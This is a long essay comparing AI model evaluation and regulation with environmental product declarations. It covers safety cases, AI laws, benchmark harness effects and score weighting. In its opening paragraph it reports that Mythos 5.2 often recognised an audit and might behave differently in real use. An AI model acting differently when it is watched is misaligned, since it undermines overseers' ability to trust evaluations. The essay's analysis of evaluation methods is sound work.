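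Test scores are most useful for the inability argument, since a model that fails every virology test is unlikely to be much help to an attacker. But developers become less able to make this argument as their models improve. Once Anthropic had placed Mythos 5.1 at CB-1, it could only argue that its safeguards would keep attackers from getting the model's help with weapons. Supporting that claim requires evidence on its filters, user vetting and protection against model theft, which a sheet of capability scores does not contain. The alignment argument is even harder to support with test results, because a model that recognises an audit, as Mythos 5.2 often did, may behave differently in real use.

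Safety cases can also be bad, and flaws may be harder to see in a long argument than in a number. In 2006 a British Nimrod surveillance aircraft caught fire and crashed in Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board, although its safety case had recently been completed. In *The Nimrod Review* (2009), the lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave found that the people responsible for the safety case had assumed from the start that the aircraft was safe, because it had flown for decades, and had treated the work as a paper exercise. An AI developer with a product ready to launch has at least as strong a reason to assume that the product is safe. Someone else therefore has to judge the case, and needs a standard for how much risk is too much.

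### What the law requires

Legislators have so far let developers set that standard. The first three measures in the table are complete, and the other three are proposals in the US Congress.

| Measure | Who decides whether a model's risk is acceptable | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice for general-purpose AI | The developer, by criteria it gives to the EU's AI Office | Voluntary, published in July 2025. The legal duties behind it have applied since August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them since August 2026 |
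| California's SB 53 | The developer, by thresholds it publishes | In force since January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | The developer | Signed in December 2025, takes effect in January 2027 |
| FRONTIER Act | The developer, but a federal regulator could block a dangerous model | Not law |
| MONITOR Act | A federal regulator, before release | Not law |
| SAFE AI Act | The developer, but a federal regulator could block a dangerous model | Discussion draft |

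The EU's code comes closest to requiring a safety case. A developer that signs it must send the AI Office its framework and, before launch, a report on each model that poses systemic risks. The report must contain evaluation results, a justification of why the remaining risks are acceptable, and the conditions that would invalidate that justification. The developer writes its own criteria but may not go ahead with a model that fails them. Most of this stays between the developer and the AI Office. The public gets a summary only where one is needed to assess or reduce the risks.

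SB 53 requires large frontier developers to publish their frameworks. When they release a model, they must also summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, and the role of any outside evaluators. The law defines a catastrophe as an incident with more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, but it sets no probability above which a company must stop. A company that breaks its own framework risks a fine of up to $1 million per violation, although Stelling and colleagues consider it legally unclear what counts as a violation. The fine gives companies a reason to promise little. But they can no longer weaken their promises quietly, because a company that makes a material change to its framework must publish its reasons within 30 days.

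New York came closer to setting a limit. The version of the RAISE Act that its legislature passed in June 2025 would have banned large developers from deploying models that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act after agreeing with the legislature on amendments that removed this ban and brought the text close to California's. Developers will have to publish a framework and report safety incidents within 72 hours.

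The proposals in Congress would give the government more power. According to *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), from the publication Transformer, each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws. Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act contains no binding federal safety standards, while Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before an advanced model is released. Just as a Danish builder can't take the carbon out of a finished building, a developer can't take back a model that anyone can download, so the timing of approval matters most for these models.

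The SAFE AI Act, which has one Republican backer, would place government evaluators inside AI companies and let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow. Most of its measures would take 18 months to start. It would also make developers liable to third parties harmed by their models' unintended actions. Liability would work better for a leaked medical record than for a pandemic, because no company could pay the costs of a pandemic.

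### Measurement first?

Supporters of publishing figures alone can reply that a limit is worthless until everyone measures the same thing. A regulator that set a limit of 50% on the virology test would have banned OpenAI's o3 under the easier version of the test and allowed it under the harder one.

Before California could set limits, its Department of General Services had to make sure that all EPDs for a material followed the same category rules, according to Cox and Milko's *Lessons Learned from California Buy Clean* (2022), a memo for the think tank Third Way. Even then, revising the rules can move a factory's figure by several percentage points when nothing in the factory has changed. One programme operator supplied wrong data for an industry average, and the resulting limit would have stood for three years if nobody had caught the mistake. In its later study, the department still found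 that its two kinds of average disagreed, and suggested that different consultants, assumptions and software might be part of the reason.

Declared data also helped make emissions limits for buildings possible in Denmark. Tozan and colleagues could calculate the emissions of 163 buildings because they had standard figures for common materials. Some of these figures came from a new Danish database that uses EPDs to give typical values for the 30 most used materials.

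This history supports common measurement, but it doesn't show that limits must wait for complete data. Denmark introduced the duty to calculate and its first limit on the same day. Its rules still don't require manufacturers to declare the climate impact of their products, according to the European Commission's *Notification of a draft text from a Member State* (2025). The EU is taking a similar approach for all its members. A Council of the European Union document sets a January 2027 deadline for national plans to introduce limits on buildings' life-cycle emissions. The duty to disclose those emissions begins in 2028 for large new buildings and extends to all new buildings in 2030.

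California's limits may have produced some of the data, since a factory that needs an EPD to sell to the state has a reason to get one. Cox and Milko report that when the department set the limits, only one rebar manufacturer had supplied EPDs for individual factories, and no glassmaker had. By the 2025 review, seven rebar manufacturers had declared 27 factories and one glassmaker had declared five. Other states had started similar programmes, so California's limits don't account for all of the increase.

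An AI regulator could copy Denmark by making every frontier developer report the same few figures and starting with a limit that only the worst models fail. It would have to work much faster than construction regulators do. If Anthropic kept replacing its top model every ten weeks, it would do so about 15 times between two of California's reviews.

The regulator also couldn't derive a limit on help with biological weapons from current practice, which is how California and Denmark set their emissions limits. If the average model could already help someone make a weapon, a limit set at the average would allow that help. The regulator would have to start from the harm it wants to prevent, as the Reduction Roadmap did with the Paris Agreement, but nobody seems to have found a reliable way to translate a tolerable risk of mass death into a score on a virology test.

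## Can results from different sources be compared?

If one developer's 2% and another's 3% come from different tests, a purchasing officer who compares three models, an expert who grades them and a regulator who sets a limit are all misled. The problem is most serious when developers publish figures without a verdict, because buyers can then only use the figures to compare models. EPD programmes have had written conditions for comparability since 2006, and researchers have since checked how well real EPDs meet them.

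### The conditions for comparing two EPDs

Clause 6.7.2 of the 2006 edition of ISO 14025, as BBSQ reprinted it, lists what two EPDs must have in common to be called comparable. Some elements must be identical and others only equivalent. The right-hand column shows how each condition applies to two windows.

| Element | Must be | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Definition of the product category, including function and use | Identical | Both products are windows for the same kind of building |
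| Functional unit | Identical | Both figures refer to 1 square metre with the same insulation value for 25 years |
| Units of measurement | Identical | Both give energy in megajoules |
| Criteria for which inputs and outputs to count | Identical | Both ignore the same minor materials |
| Calculation procedures | Identical | Both turn gas use into emissions in the same way |
| Choice of impact categories and rules for calculating them | Identical | Both convert methane to CO2-equivalent with the same factor |
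| Indicators reported | Identical | Both report water use, or neither does |
| System boundary and any omitted life cycle stages | Equivalent | Both run from raw material to disposal |
| Description and required quality of the data | Equivalent | Both use data of similar age and precision |
| Methods of data collection | Equivalent | One factory meters its gas, the other reads it off its bills |
| Allocation | Equivalent | Factories that also make doors divide their emissions between doors and windows in a similar way |
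| Rules on additional information, declared materials, instructions and format | Equivalent | Both sheets cover the same topics |
| Period of validity | Equivalent | Both are valid for five years |

ISO's list of definitions does not include "equivalent", so two experts could disagree about whether a gas bill is equivalent to a meter reading. Comparing EPDs that cover only part of a life cycle, as Albomay's does, also requires that the missing stages either have no significant impact or be the same for both products. Two ingots of the same alloy would probably meet this condition, since gearboxes cast from either one are used and scrapped in the same way.

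Most of the conditions concern the rules behind an EPD, so two EPDs that follow the same category rules should meet them almost automatically. If the rules differ, the reader has to check each condition. In *Environmental Product Declarations (EPD)*, a 2024 guide for the British construction industry, Foster and Anderson call the conditions "a stringent set of criteria" and show how much work readers can face in checking them.

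One example is a builder choosing between two concrete blocks. If one EPD gives its figures per cubic metre and the other per kilogram, the builder converts both to 1 square metre of wall that can carry the required load. The builder then adds transport from each factory to the site and, if the blocks differ in size, the mortar each wall needs. For an outside wall, the less insulating block also needs extra insulation, which has its own impact. Finally, concrete slowly reabsorbs CO2 from the air, and the builder must make sure both calculations treat this the same way.

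Even then, some figures are in different units. Albomay reports acidification in moles of hydrogen-ion equivalent, while EPDs under the previous version of the European construction standard report it in kilograms of sulphur dioxide equivalent. Results from the two main background databases are also unlikely to be comparable without an expert's help. Foster and Anderson advise readers to treat every declared value as a point in a range. The more two EPDs differ in method, the larger the gap they advise readers to look for before concluding that the products differ.

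The 2026 edition has a separate clause on comparability in its requirements for EPDs. In the final draft, ISO calls the category rules the basis for valid comparisons. ISO also made two existing technical specifications, on writing category rules and on mutual recognition of EPDs between programmes, part of the standard's requirements. EPD Australasia's *Core EPD Programme and EPD standard updated* (2026) presents this as a way to harmonise programmes further. But ISO still only encourages operators to align their rules. The change will also take years to reach buyers, because an EPD published just before the new edition can remain valid until 2031. The studies below all concern EPDs from before the change.

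### How far EPDs fall short

Gelowitz and McArthur (2017), in *Comparison of type III environmental product declarations for construction products*, examined 50 EPDs for insulation, flooring and cladding, and the 13 sets of category rules they followed. They found that 38% of the EPDs lacked information that ISO requires and 8% contained contradictory information. Comparability within a product category ranged from 1% to 24%. Among EPDs written to the same category rules, it ranged from 8% to 83%, so sharing rules did not ensure comparability.

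The rule books averaged fewer than four EPDs each, so the extreme values may come from only a few comparisons. The test may also have been stricter than ISO's. Gelowitz's (2016) thesis on the same three product categories, *Evaluating the comparability of environmental product declarations*, found that some EPDs met the international standards but failed his own framework. The missing information is harder to excuse, since these EPDs had all supposedly passed verification.

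Complete EPDs can still give different results for the same product if their rules differ. Researchers modelled a triple-glazed window from a fictional Danish factory under the rules of four programmes: EPD Denmark, EPD Norway, the German programme IBU and the International EPD System. The calculated climate impact varied between programmes, even though the window and the functional unit (1 square metre with a stated insulation value for 25 years) stayed the same.

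The biggest change came from a default value. IBU lets manufacturers assume that their windows last 50 years if they can't determine the actual lifetime. A window that lasts 50 years has used up half its life after 25, so the calculation counts half a window per functional unit. This halves the emissions from making, transporting and disposing of the window, but not those from washing it, because a full square metre of glass still needs washing for 25 years. The total therefore fell by 43% instead of 50%, which implies that washing made up about 14% of the original total.

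A European rule book for windows and doors, which the researchers applied under EPD Denmark, allows a default of up to 30 years. At 30 years, the functional unit requires 25/30 of a window, or 0.83. The table shows both cases, with the original total set at 100.

| Assumed life | Windows needed | The window itself | Washing | Total | Fall the researchers reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 years | 1 | 86 | 14 | 100 | |
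| 30 years | 0.83 | 72 | 14 | 86 | 17% |
| 50 years | 0.5 | 43 | 14 | 57 | 43% |

The 17% matches the saving on the window itself, since 1 − 25/30 is 16.7%. But with washing unchanged, the total should fall by only about 14%. Other differences between the rules, such as assumptions about disposal, may explain the difference.

Under EPD Norway's rules, the total was close to the original, but partly by chance, because a 12% lower figure for production roughly offset an 83% higher figure for washing. A buyer who compared only the totals would have thought that the two programmes agreed.

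These percentages come from one hypothetical window, so they are weak evidence about other products. A careful reader could correct for most of the 43% by finding the assumed lifetime and recalculating. But a manufacturer that knows the rules can choose the programme that makes its window look best, and in Germany it has at least three options.

Real EPDs can differ by much more. Soust-Verdaguer and Palumbo (2025), in *How Consistent are the Environmental Data in Environmental Product Declarations*, compared about 100 EPDs for precast concrete products in Europe. For uninsulated concrete blocks, the climate impact up to the factory gate ranged from 3.79 to 91.4 kilograms of CO2-equivalent per square metre, a factor of 24. Much of this difference may be real, because a square metre of thick blocks contains more concrete than a square metre of thin ones. They found less variation among products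 declared by weight and suggest that EPDs could give both units. However, a builder can't work out how much wall he is getting from either a tonne or a square metre of unspecified thickness.

The most consistent EPDs in the sample were for certain floor slabs and joists, and all came from one programme operator. There were only five, so they are weak evidence that using a single operator would make EPDs consistent.

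### What is missing from AI results

Readers of AI results often lack the information to work through a list like ISO's. Ghosh, Reuel and colleagues used the data behind their Evaluation Cards website to audit about 50,000 publicly reported combinations of a model, a benchmark and a metric. They found that 96.5% lacked at least one of the basic settings needed to rerun the test. The maximum answer length was missing from 95.6% and the temperature from 93.9%. For tests of AI agents, the evaluation's plan and limits were missing every time.

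For 180 model-benchmark pairs, both the developer and an outsider had reported results. The outsiders disclosed 16.6% of the basic settings on average, and the developers disclosed none. The benchmarks were also poorly documented, with a median completeness of 10.7%, or 3 of the 28 fields that the site checks.

Some of these settings may appear in a paper or code repository but be missing from the site, which collects many results automatically from leaderboards. The purchasing officer may well be reading the same leaderboards, and so may not see the settings either.

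For 98.2% of the pairs of model and benchmark, only one party had reported a result, so the public record doesn't show whether a second tester would have got the same score. Results that came only from the developer were most common for agent benchmarks, at 15.1%, and rare for safety benchmarks, at 0.8%. Readers therefore most often have to rely on the developer's own results for agent benchmarks, whose plans and limits are also never documented.

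Where different organisations had reported the same model on the same metric, their scores differed by more than 5% of the scale in 94 of 181 cases, or 51.9%. The sampling error on this share is about 7 percentage points either way. A bigger problem is that the 181 cases aren't a random sample. Outsiders presumably retest famous models more often than obscure ones, and may be most eager to retest results they doubt. The 5% threshold also makes no allowance for score differences that arise by chance.

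The paper gives a much lower share, 7.2%, for all pairs with more than one reporter. This larger group probably includes many pairs whose reporters used different metrics, so their scores can't be compared. The audit can't show how often testers would disagree about results that nobody has repeated.

### How the harness changes the score

Honest testers can get very different results from the same model. Two methods are common on multiple-choice tests, for instance. A tester can let the model write an answer and then look for the letter it chose, or calculate which option the model gives the highest probability.

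In *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent*, Berriche, Shalby and colleagues (2026) scored models on RedSage-Bench, a set of 30,000 cybersecurity questions, using both written answers and probabilities. Google's Gemma-4 scored 45.7% with written answers and 86.6% with probabilities, while Alibaba's Qwen3.6 scored 85.9% and 59.2%. A buyer who saw only the written-answer results would think Qwen3.6 was better by 40 points, and one who saw only the probability results would think Gemma-4 was better by 27. Berriche and colleagues don't consider either method right in general.

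These two models are extreme cases, since the median gap across the eight models that showed a difference was 2.8 points. But a reader who sees one score for one model cannot tell whether that model is an extreme case.

Berriche and colleagues made the comparison as part of an audit of eight cybersecurity benchmarks with ten models, which also found some outright faults. One benchmark, SecEval, limits answers to five tokens, but the service that hosts OpenAI's GPT-5.4 rejects any request with a limit below 16, so every request failed. The scoring program then searched the error messages for answers and picked up stray letters, which gave GPT-5.4 a score of 0.3%. With a limit of 16 tokens, the model scored 81.4%.

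Another benchmark scores only the answers that its software can read. The software could read two of Gemma-4's 1,000 answers. Both were correct, so the score was 100%. The score would be 0.2% if unreadable answers counted as wrong. Gemma-4 scored 70.9% on a harness that Berriche and colleagues built to treat all the benchmarks consistently.

The denominator matters just as much for safety tests. Suppose a tester sends 1,000 harmful requests, a filter blocks 600, and the model gives harmful answers to 20 of the remaining 400. The failure rate is 2% of all requests or 5% of those that reached the model. Both figures are useful, but if two developers get these same results and one reports 2% while the other reports 5%, a buyer who compares them will wrongly conclude that the first product is safer.

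When Berriche and colleagues ran all ten models on their own harness, nine moved by at least three places in the ranking on at least one benchmark. The tenth, GPT-5.4, never moved by more than one place. Luck in the choice of questions can't explain these changes. Still, most of the 23 tasks separated the same strong models from the same weak ones, and a single underlying factor explained 95% of the variation in scores. The rankings are unreliable mainly for models of similar ability, which are the ones a buyer is likely to shortlist.

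Mistakes like the five-token limit can be fixed, but scores can also differ when every choice is reasonable. In *There Is No Neutral Harness*, Parupudi (2026) gave 3,679 multiple-choice questions to 12 open models under 26 reasonable harness configurations, which differed in option order, prompt format and scoring method. One model, gemma4-31b, scored from 31% to 89% depending on the configuration.

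Four models came first under at least one configuration. Between them, two won all 24 configurations with written answers, and the other two each won one configuration with probabilities, by margins of one and three questions. Anyone who rejects probabilities as a way to score chatbots would still have two winners. Labelling the options with digits instead of letters was enough to move first place from gemma4-31b to qwen3-14b, a smaller model from another company, whatever the order of the options.

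Parupudi also counted how many configurations reversed the order of each pair of neighbouring models in his main ranking. The table shows six of the eleven pairs.

| Higher-ranked model | Lower-ranked model | Gap in the main ranking, in points | Configurations that reverse the order, out of 26 |
|---|---|---|---|
| gemma4-12b | qwen3-14b | 0.1 | 21 |
| gemma4-31b | llama3.3-70b | 4.8 | 8 |
| qwen3-4b | gemma4-e4b | 4.8 | 12 |
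| qwen3-32b | qwen3-4b | 5.2 | 1 |
| gemma4-e4b | llama3.1-8b | 5.8 | 8 |
| mixtral-8x7b | llama3.2-3b | 8.2 | 0 |

On a test of this length, a five-point gap is far too large to be explained by chance in the choice of questions, but a different and equally reasonable harness could often reverse it. The five-point gap that held up best when the harness changed was between two models of the same family. Perhaps such models react similarly to a change of harness, which would make a developer's comparisons between its own models more reliable than its comparisons with competitors, but one pair is weak evidence for this.

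Parupudi makes the stronger claim that neighbouring models are practically tied on questions both answer "stably". A question counts as stable for a model only if all 26 configurations give the same result, right or wrong. A model that scores 31% under one configuration can therefore have at most 31% of questions stably right, however well it does under the others. This definition excludes most of the test questions, leaving fewer than 100 for some pairs of models. Parupudi acknowledges that a tie on so few questions doesn't show that the models are equally good.

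Both studies are narrow. Parupudi tested only open models with up to 70 billion parameters, on questions with four options. Berriche and colleagues included two proprietary models, GPT-5.4 and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6, but tested only cybersecurity. GPT-5.4 hardly moved in their rankings, while Sonnet 4.6 moved by five places on two of the eight benchmarks. Even a capable model can score badly with a bad harness. GPT-5.4 scored 0.3% on a test where it could get 81.4%.

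### What the rules should fix

ISO's distinction between identical and equivalent elements would be useful for AI evaluation rules. The version of the tasks, the metric and the scoring method should be identical for every model. The treatment of refusals and unreadable answers and the formula for combining results from several tasks should also be identical, because all these choices define what the number means. Parupudi's results suggest starting with the scoring method, because it changed more answers than the prompt format or the order of the options.

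Other settings need only be equivalent, not identical, because identical settings can put one model at a disadvantage. For example, RedSage-Bench's official settings stop the model at its first line break. This doesn't harm a model that answers immediately, but Qwen3.6 reasons first, so the harness cut it off before it chose an answer. Removing this limit and giving the model room to finish raised its score by 85.9 points. A good rule would require testers to let each model finish its answer within the overall budget, and let them decide the technical details.

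The committee would then need a way to notice when equivalence has failed. Berriche and colleagues recommend that testers publish the share of invalid responses. The rules could go further and forbid publishing a score if more than, say, 1% of the answers were unreadable. Such a rule would have blocked both GPT-5.4's score of 0.3% and Gemma-4's score of 100%.

Some scoring choices have no correct answer. Someone has to decide whether a model gets any credit for finding two of three right options, or whether "Fancy Bear" counts when the answer key has APT28, another name for the same hacker group. Berriche and colleagues want benchmark designers to settle such points in the scoring code, since a written description leaves room for interpretation. Their audit supports this, because the documentation alone was not enough to reproduce 44 of the 72 settings they looked for across the eight benchmarks.

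They also advise testers to keep the model's raw answers. If a committee later changes the rules for partial credit, the tester can rescore the old answers without rerunning the model, so old and new results stay comparable. This would work even if the developer has since withdrawn the model.

The rules could let developers publish a second result from their own harness, marked as not comparable. The developer usually knows best how to get good work out of its model. A regulator worried about misuse also wants to know the most that a model can do, since an attacker won't be limited to the standard harness.

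Parupudi would like every score to come with its range across harnesses. That would be honest, but a range from 31% to 89% doesn't help anyone choose a model. It would also be slow for agent tests, where a single run can take hours. A committee could compromise by fixing one harness for the main result and requiring a few harness variations on a small sample of tasks, so that readers can see which scores are sensitive to the harness.

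### Would one central tester be enough?

A single body that tested every model on the same harness would remove most of these differences. It could also make up for vague rules, because it would apply one reading to every model, while two companies may read the same rule differently. Gelowitz and McArthur found poor comparability even among some EPDs that followed the same rule book, and they attributed this partly to the poor quality of several rule books.

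But testing every model with the same harness doesn't make the harness neutral. A central tester that labelled the options with letters would have ranked gemma4-31b first, and one that used digits would have ranked qwen3-14b first. Its staff might never know that the labels had affected the ranking. Developers would also tune their models to the official harness, so scores could rise without the models improving for customers who use them differently.

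A central tester would also make mistakes harder to catch. If one had run RedSage-Bench with its official settings, Qwen3.6 would have looked useless in every comparison, and no second result would have contradicted the first. Most AI results already come from only one source. A central tester would make them consistent with each other but wouldn't provide a second result to check each one against.

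Some people in the EPD field would like a single operator for Europe, perhaps the European Commission, but ISO has kept many operators and asks them to recognise each other's work. AI evaluation could likewise have several testers who follow the same rules. It could also add a check that EPD programmes lack, in which each tester regularly retests a random selection of the models the others have tested.

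If two testers each ran the same 1,000 tasks on a model that solves about 80% of them, their scores would rarely differ by more than 3.5 points by chance. A larger gap would mean that the rules had failed to specify something that affects scores, and the testers could compare their stored answers to find out what it was. Because the selection was random, the retests would also show how often testers disagree in general, which 181 hand-picked cases can't show.

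## Can any weighting of the results be justified?

Even if every tester measured the same thing in the same way, each of the purchasing officer's three models would probably be best at something. To choose one, she has to decide how much each result matters. With an overall score, someone else has already made that decision for her, and specialists in life cycle assessment have long disagreed about whether anyone should.

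### What ISO allows

ISO 14040, the 2006 standard that sets out the principles of life cycle assessment (LCA), is still in force. It says there is "no scientific basis for reducing LCA results to a single overall score", because weighting requires value choices (reprint by the Bahamas Bureau of Standards & Quality, 2023).

ISO 14040 allows value choices, but only for decisions that can't be based on natural science or, failing that, on other sciences or international conventions. ISO 14044, which contains the detailed requirements, accordingly makes weighting optional. *Environmental management* (Bahamas Bureau of Standards & Quality, 2025) recommends publishing the unweighted results alongside the weighted ones and suggests trying several sets of weights to see whether the conclusion changes.

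ISO 14044 bans weighting only in studies meant to support a comparative assertion disclosed to the public. Such a study must compare the products indicator by indicator, and its impact figures can't be the sole basis for claiming that one product is better overall than another, or just as good.

| Use of the results | Does ISO 14044 allow weighting? |
|---|---|
| A window maker chooses between two of its own designs | Yes |
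| A window maker publishes a study of one window and makes no claim about competitors | Yes |
| A window maker publishes a study to show that its window is better than a competitor's, or equal to it | No |
| An EPD | The ban doesn't apply, because an EPD is not a comparative assertion |

Even without the ISO ban on weighting, the International EPD System bars weighted results from its EPDs. The ISO ban would matter if a manufacturer weighted the figures from two windows' EPDs and advertised its own window as the greener one.

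The US agency NIST applies the same distinction in BEES Online, its tool for assessing building products. It offers users several weighting schemes to help them interpret the results, but refers them to the unweighted results for environmental claims. Under an equivalent rule for AI, a developer could use a weighted score to decide which version of a model to release, but not to advertise the model as safer overall than a competitor's.

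The ban exists because people with different preferences can draw different rankings from the same results. A later ISO specification covers weighting and single scores in detail but recommends no particular method, since all of them rest on value choices (Bureau of Indian Standards, *Environmental management*, 2024).

Researchers who favour weighting reply that a buyer can't avoid it. The Dutch consultancy CE Delft argues in *On weighting* that the impacts have to be made comparable before anyone can choose between products. Specialists in life cycle assessment surveyed by Pizzol et al. (2016) considered weighted scores relevant to decisions but wanted them to be more robust. Researchers can also study values systematically, for example by surveying the public or estimating what people would pay to avoid some damage. This makes the weights traceable, but someone still has to decide whose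 values to count.

### Two weightings, two winners

Suppose two models take three tests, each scored from 0 to 100.

| | Test 1 | Test 2 | Test 3 | Equal weights | Weights of 50%, 25% and 25% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 80 | 70 | 60 | 70 | 72.5 |
| Model B | 70 | 85 | 58 | 71 | 70.75 |

With equal weights, B wins by a point. If the first test counts for half, A wins by 1.75 points. Choosing equal weights is also a judgment that a point on any test is worth as much as a point on any other. The hospital has no reason to make that judgment if the first test measures resistance to prompt injection and the second measures knowledge of organic chemistry.

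If the other two tests share the remaining weight equally, A overtakes B when the first test's weight reaches about 39%. An officer who adds up scores this way and buys A has therefore given the first test at least that much weight, perhaps without noticing. Or she may set a limit instead, rejecting any model that scores below 60 on test 3, which rules out B without any weights.

### A model that nobody would buy

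Test results often come in different units, such as percentages and minutes, so a scorer has to convert them to a common scale before averaging. One common method gives the best model on each test a score of 1, the worst a 0, and the others a value in between. In a new example, model A scores 80 on the first test and 60 on the second, B scores 70 and 72, and C scores 60 and 50.

On the first test, A gets 1, B gets 0.5 and C gets 0. On the second, B gets 1, C gets 0, and A gets 10/22, or 0.45, because it is 10 points above C in a range of 22. B wins with an average of 0.75 to A's 0.73.

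Then another company releases model D, which scores 60 and 20. Nobody would choose D, since A and B both beat it on both tests. But scores on the second test now range from 20 to 72, so A's 60 becomes 40/52, or 0.77. A's average rises to 0.88 while B's stays at 0.75, so A now leads even though neither model has changed.

If the scorer removes both C and D, A and B tie at 0.5. A and B can therefore finish in either order, or tie, depending on which weaker models are on the list. D affects the ranking because it stretches the scale of the second test, which makes each point on that test count for less and in effect changes the weights. A developer could exploit this by submitting an old, bad model of its own.

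A fixed reference prevents the problem. The reference amounts in the EU's Product Environmental Footprint don't depend on which products are being compared, so a new window on the market can't change the score of an old one. Someone scoring AI systems could use human experts' scores as a fixed reference in the same way. They would still need to choose the weights, but the weights would stay the same when D appeared.

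### Arrow's theorem

A scorer might try to avoid the conversion by using only the order of the models on each test. In 1950 the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that every method of this kind has a flaw. He was writing about voting, but the proof also works if the tests are the voters and the models are the candidates. With three or more models, no method that uses only their order on each test can always produce a consistent ranking and also meet these conditions:

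- It works for every possible combination of test results.
- If every test puts one model above another, so does the overall ranking.
- The order of two models depends only on how the tests order those two, and not on any third model.
- No single test decides the ranking regardless of the others.

Zhang and Hardt (2024), in *Inherent Trade-Offs between Diversity and Stability in Multi-Task Benchmarks*, applied the theorem to benchmarks that combine many tests. In their example, nine tests rank three models, here called X, Y and Z, and a fourth model, W, is added later.

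| Number of tests | Order, best first | Order after W joins |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | X, Y, Z | X, Y, W, Z |
| 3 | Y, Z, X | Y, W, Z, X |
| 2 | Z, X, Y | Z, X, Y, W |

One popular method counts how often each model beats another. At first X and Y each have 10 wins and Z has 7. After W joins, Y has 19 and X has 16, so Y moves ahead, although every test still puts X and Y in the same order as before. (Zhang and Hardt give X 17 wins, apparently a slip that doesn't affect the result.)

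A scorer who instead takes a majority vote on each pair finds that X beats Y by six tests to three. W can't affect that vote. But Y beats Z by seven to two, and Z beats X by five to four, so the three form a cycle and no model comes first.

Arrow's theorem doesn't rule out every overall score. It doesn't apply to an average of raw scores, which uses the size of the gaps between models as well as their order. In the example with C and D, the raw averages are 70 for A and 71 for B whichever other models are on the list. But the scorer has to decide how many points on one test are worth a point on another, which is the value choice that ISO describes. The theorem shows that no method based on order can exclude the problem for every possible set of results, but it doesn't show how often the problem occurs.

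Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Arrow*, looked for this problem in the results of 23 language models on MMLU, a benchmark with 57 subjects. For each subject, the data include several measures of accuracy, the time a model takes and the length of its output. In 51 subjects, they could find a circle like the one above. In 44, they could find a model that, when added, reversed the order of two others in a ranking by average position. On world history, adding Llama 2, which was less accurate than all 15 models already on the list, moved Claude 3 Opus from third place to fifth, behind GPT-3.5.

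These counts come from a deliberate search for circles, so they show that circles can occur in most subjects but not that they usually do. Gordienko and colleagues also checked 198,702 combinations of models, measures and subjects. Majority votes gave a consistent ranking in 93.65% of them, compared with 66.64% for random orders. The 93.65% figure partly reflects the choice of measures, because four of the six were versions of accuracy that differ mainly in how strictly they match the answer. With one measure of accuracy and two of efficiency, the share fell to about 81%. Most of the combinations also included only three to five models, and circles are more likely when more models are ranked.

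### The weights inside a single test

Publishing each test result separately doesn't remove all the weighting, because a test score is itself an average over many questions. If 60% of the questions on a medical test concern cardiology, cardiology has a weight of 60%, whether or not anyone intended it.

*Benchmarks Are Not Atomic* (2025) describes BenchHub, a tool that sorts questions from 54 benchmarks by subject, the skill they require and other features. Of the English questions, 65.1% fell outside the subjects their benchmark was supposed to cover. The mix of subjects also differed between tests with similar aims. More than half of the questions in MMLU concern the humanities and social sciences, while 76.1% of those in its Korean counterpart concern science, technology, engineering and mathematics. A model's lower score on the Korean test could therefore reflect the subjects as much as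 the language.

The mix of subjects in a test affects how models rank. Among 15 open models, 29.5% of pairs ranked in the opposite order on science questions and on questions about art and sports. Models with similar averages also differed more within subjects. Among pairs whose overall accuracy differed by at most 5 points, the median difference was 1.24 points overall but 4.70 points by subject. Some of the extra difference is due to chance, because each subject has fewer questions than the whole test.

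In *The Flaw of Averages*, Uzunoğlu, Li and Khashabi (2025) propose Harmony as a measure of how well an average represents a model's performance. They divide a benchmark into groups of questions that the model treats similarly. They then multiply each group's share of the questions by a factor that shrinks as the model's accuracy on that group departs from the model's average. Harmony measures, on a scale from 0 to 1, how evenly the resulting amounts are spread across the groups.

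They calculated it for 19 benchmarks and 36 models, then removed questions from over-represented groups. Average accuracy stayed fairly stable on BoolQ, a test of yes-or-no questions. It changed substantially on PubMedQA, which asks about medical research, often by more than chance would explain. A hospital that relied on the PubMedQA average would therefore rely partly on the test designers' mix of questions.

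However, Harmony can be low even when the average is accurate. Suppose a model does equally well on four groups of questions. Harmony is 1 if the groups are the same size, but it falls to 0.42 if one group contains 85% of the questions and the others 5% each, even though the average still equals the model's accuracy on every group. A buyer would learn more from the accuracy on each group, which a declaration could list below the main figure.

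Kilograms of CO2-equivalent also combine different gases, and the conversion factors depend on the period over which the assessor counts the warming (100 years in ISO 14044's example). Once assessors agree on the period, they can use physics to calculate how much methane equals a kilogram of CO2, but there is no comparable science for calculating how many cardiology questions equal one on dermatology.

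### Comparing models without weights

If one model beats another on every indicator, it ranks higher under any weighting, so nobody needs to choose the weights. This is called dominance. For example, GPT-6 Astra dominated its predecessor on two measures of handling requests.

Dominance, where one product is better than another on every indicator, becomes rare as the list of indicators grows. EU manufacturers are due to declare 13 environmental indicators from 2030. If two products are evenly matched and the indicators are unrelated, the chance that the first product is better on all 13 is 1 in 2¹³, or 1 in 8,192. The second product has the same chance, so one of them dominates in 1 case out of 4,096.

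Real indicators are correlated, which makes dominance much more likely. Patel, El Maghraoui and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Static Leaderboards*, cite correlations of 0.32 to 0.85 between the rankings from six agent benchmarks. If every pair of 13 indicators had a correlation of 0.5, and the differences between models followed a bell curve, one model would dominate in about 1 case out of 7, which would be useful but would leave the buyer without an answer in the other six.

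One system is least likely to beat another on every result when improving one result makes another worse. Patel and colleagues describe two ways for an industrial maintenance agent to look up information. Searching once gave an accuracy of 50% to 68% in 9 to 20 seconds. Searching repeatedly gave about 90% but took around two minutes and used 4.5 to 10 times as many tokens. These figures come from only ten scenarios, but the trade-off is plausible. An engineer planning next month's repairs can wait two minutes for an answer, but one dealing with an overheating pump may not be able to.

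The buyer can still use dominance to shorten the list. In the example with four models, A beats C and D on both tests, so she can drop C and D, leaving A and B. She should also ignore leads that could be due to chance, such as the gap between 3.1% and 3.3% on the sandbox test. Otherwise a 0.2-point lead on one indicator could keep a model on the list even though it is clearly worse on the other 12.

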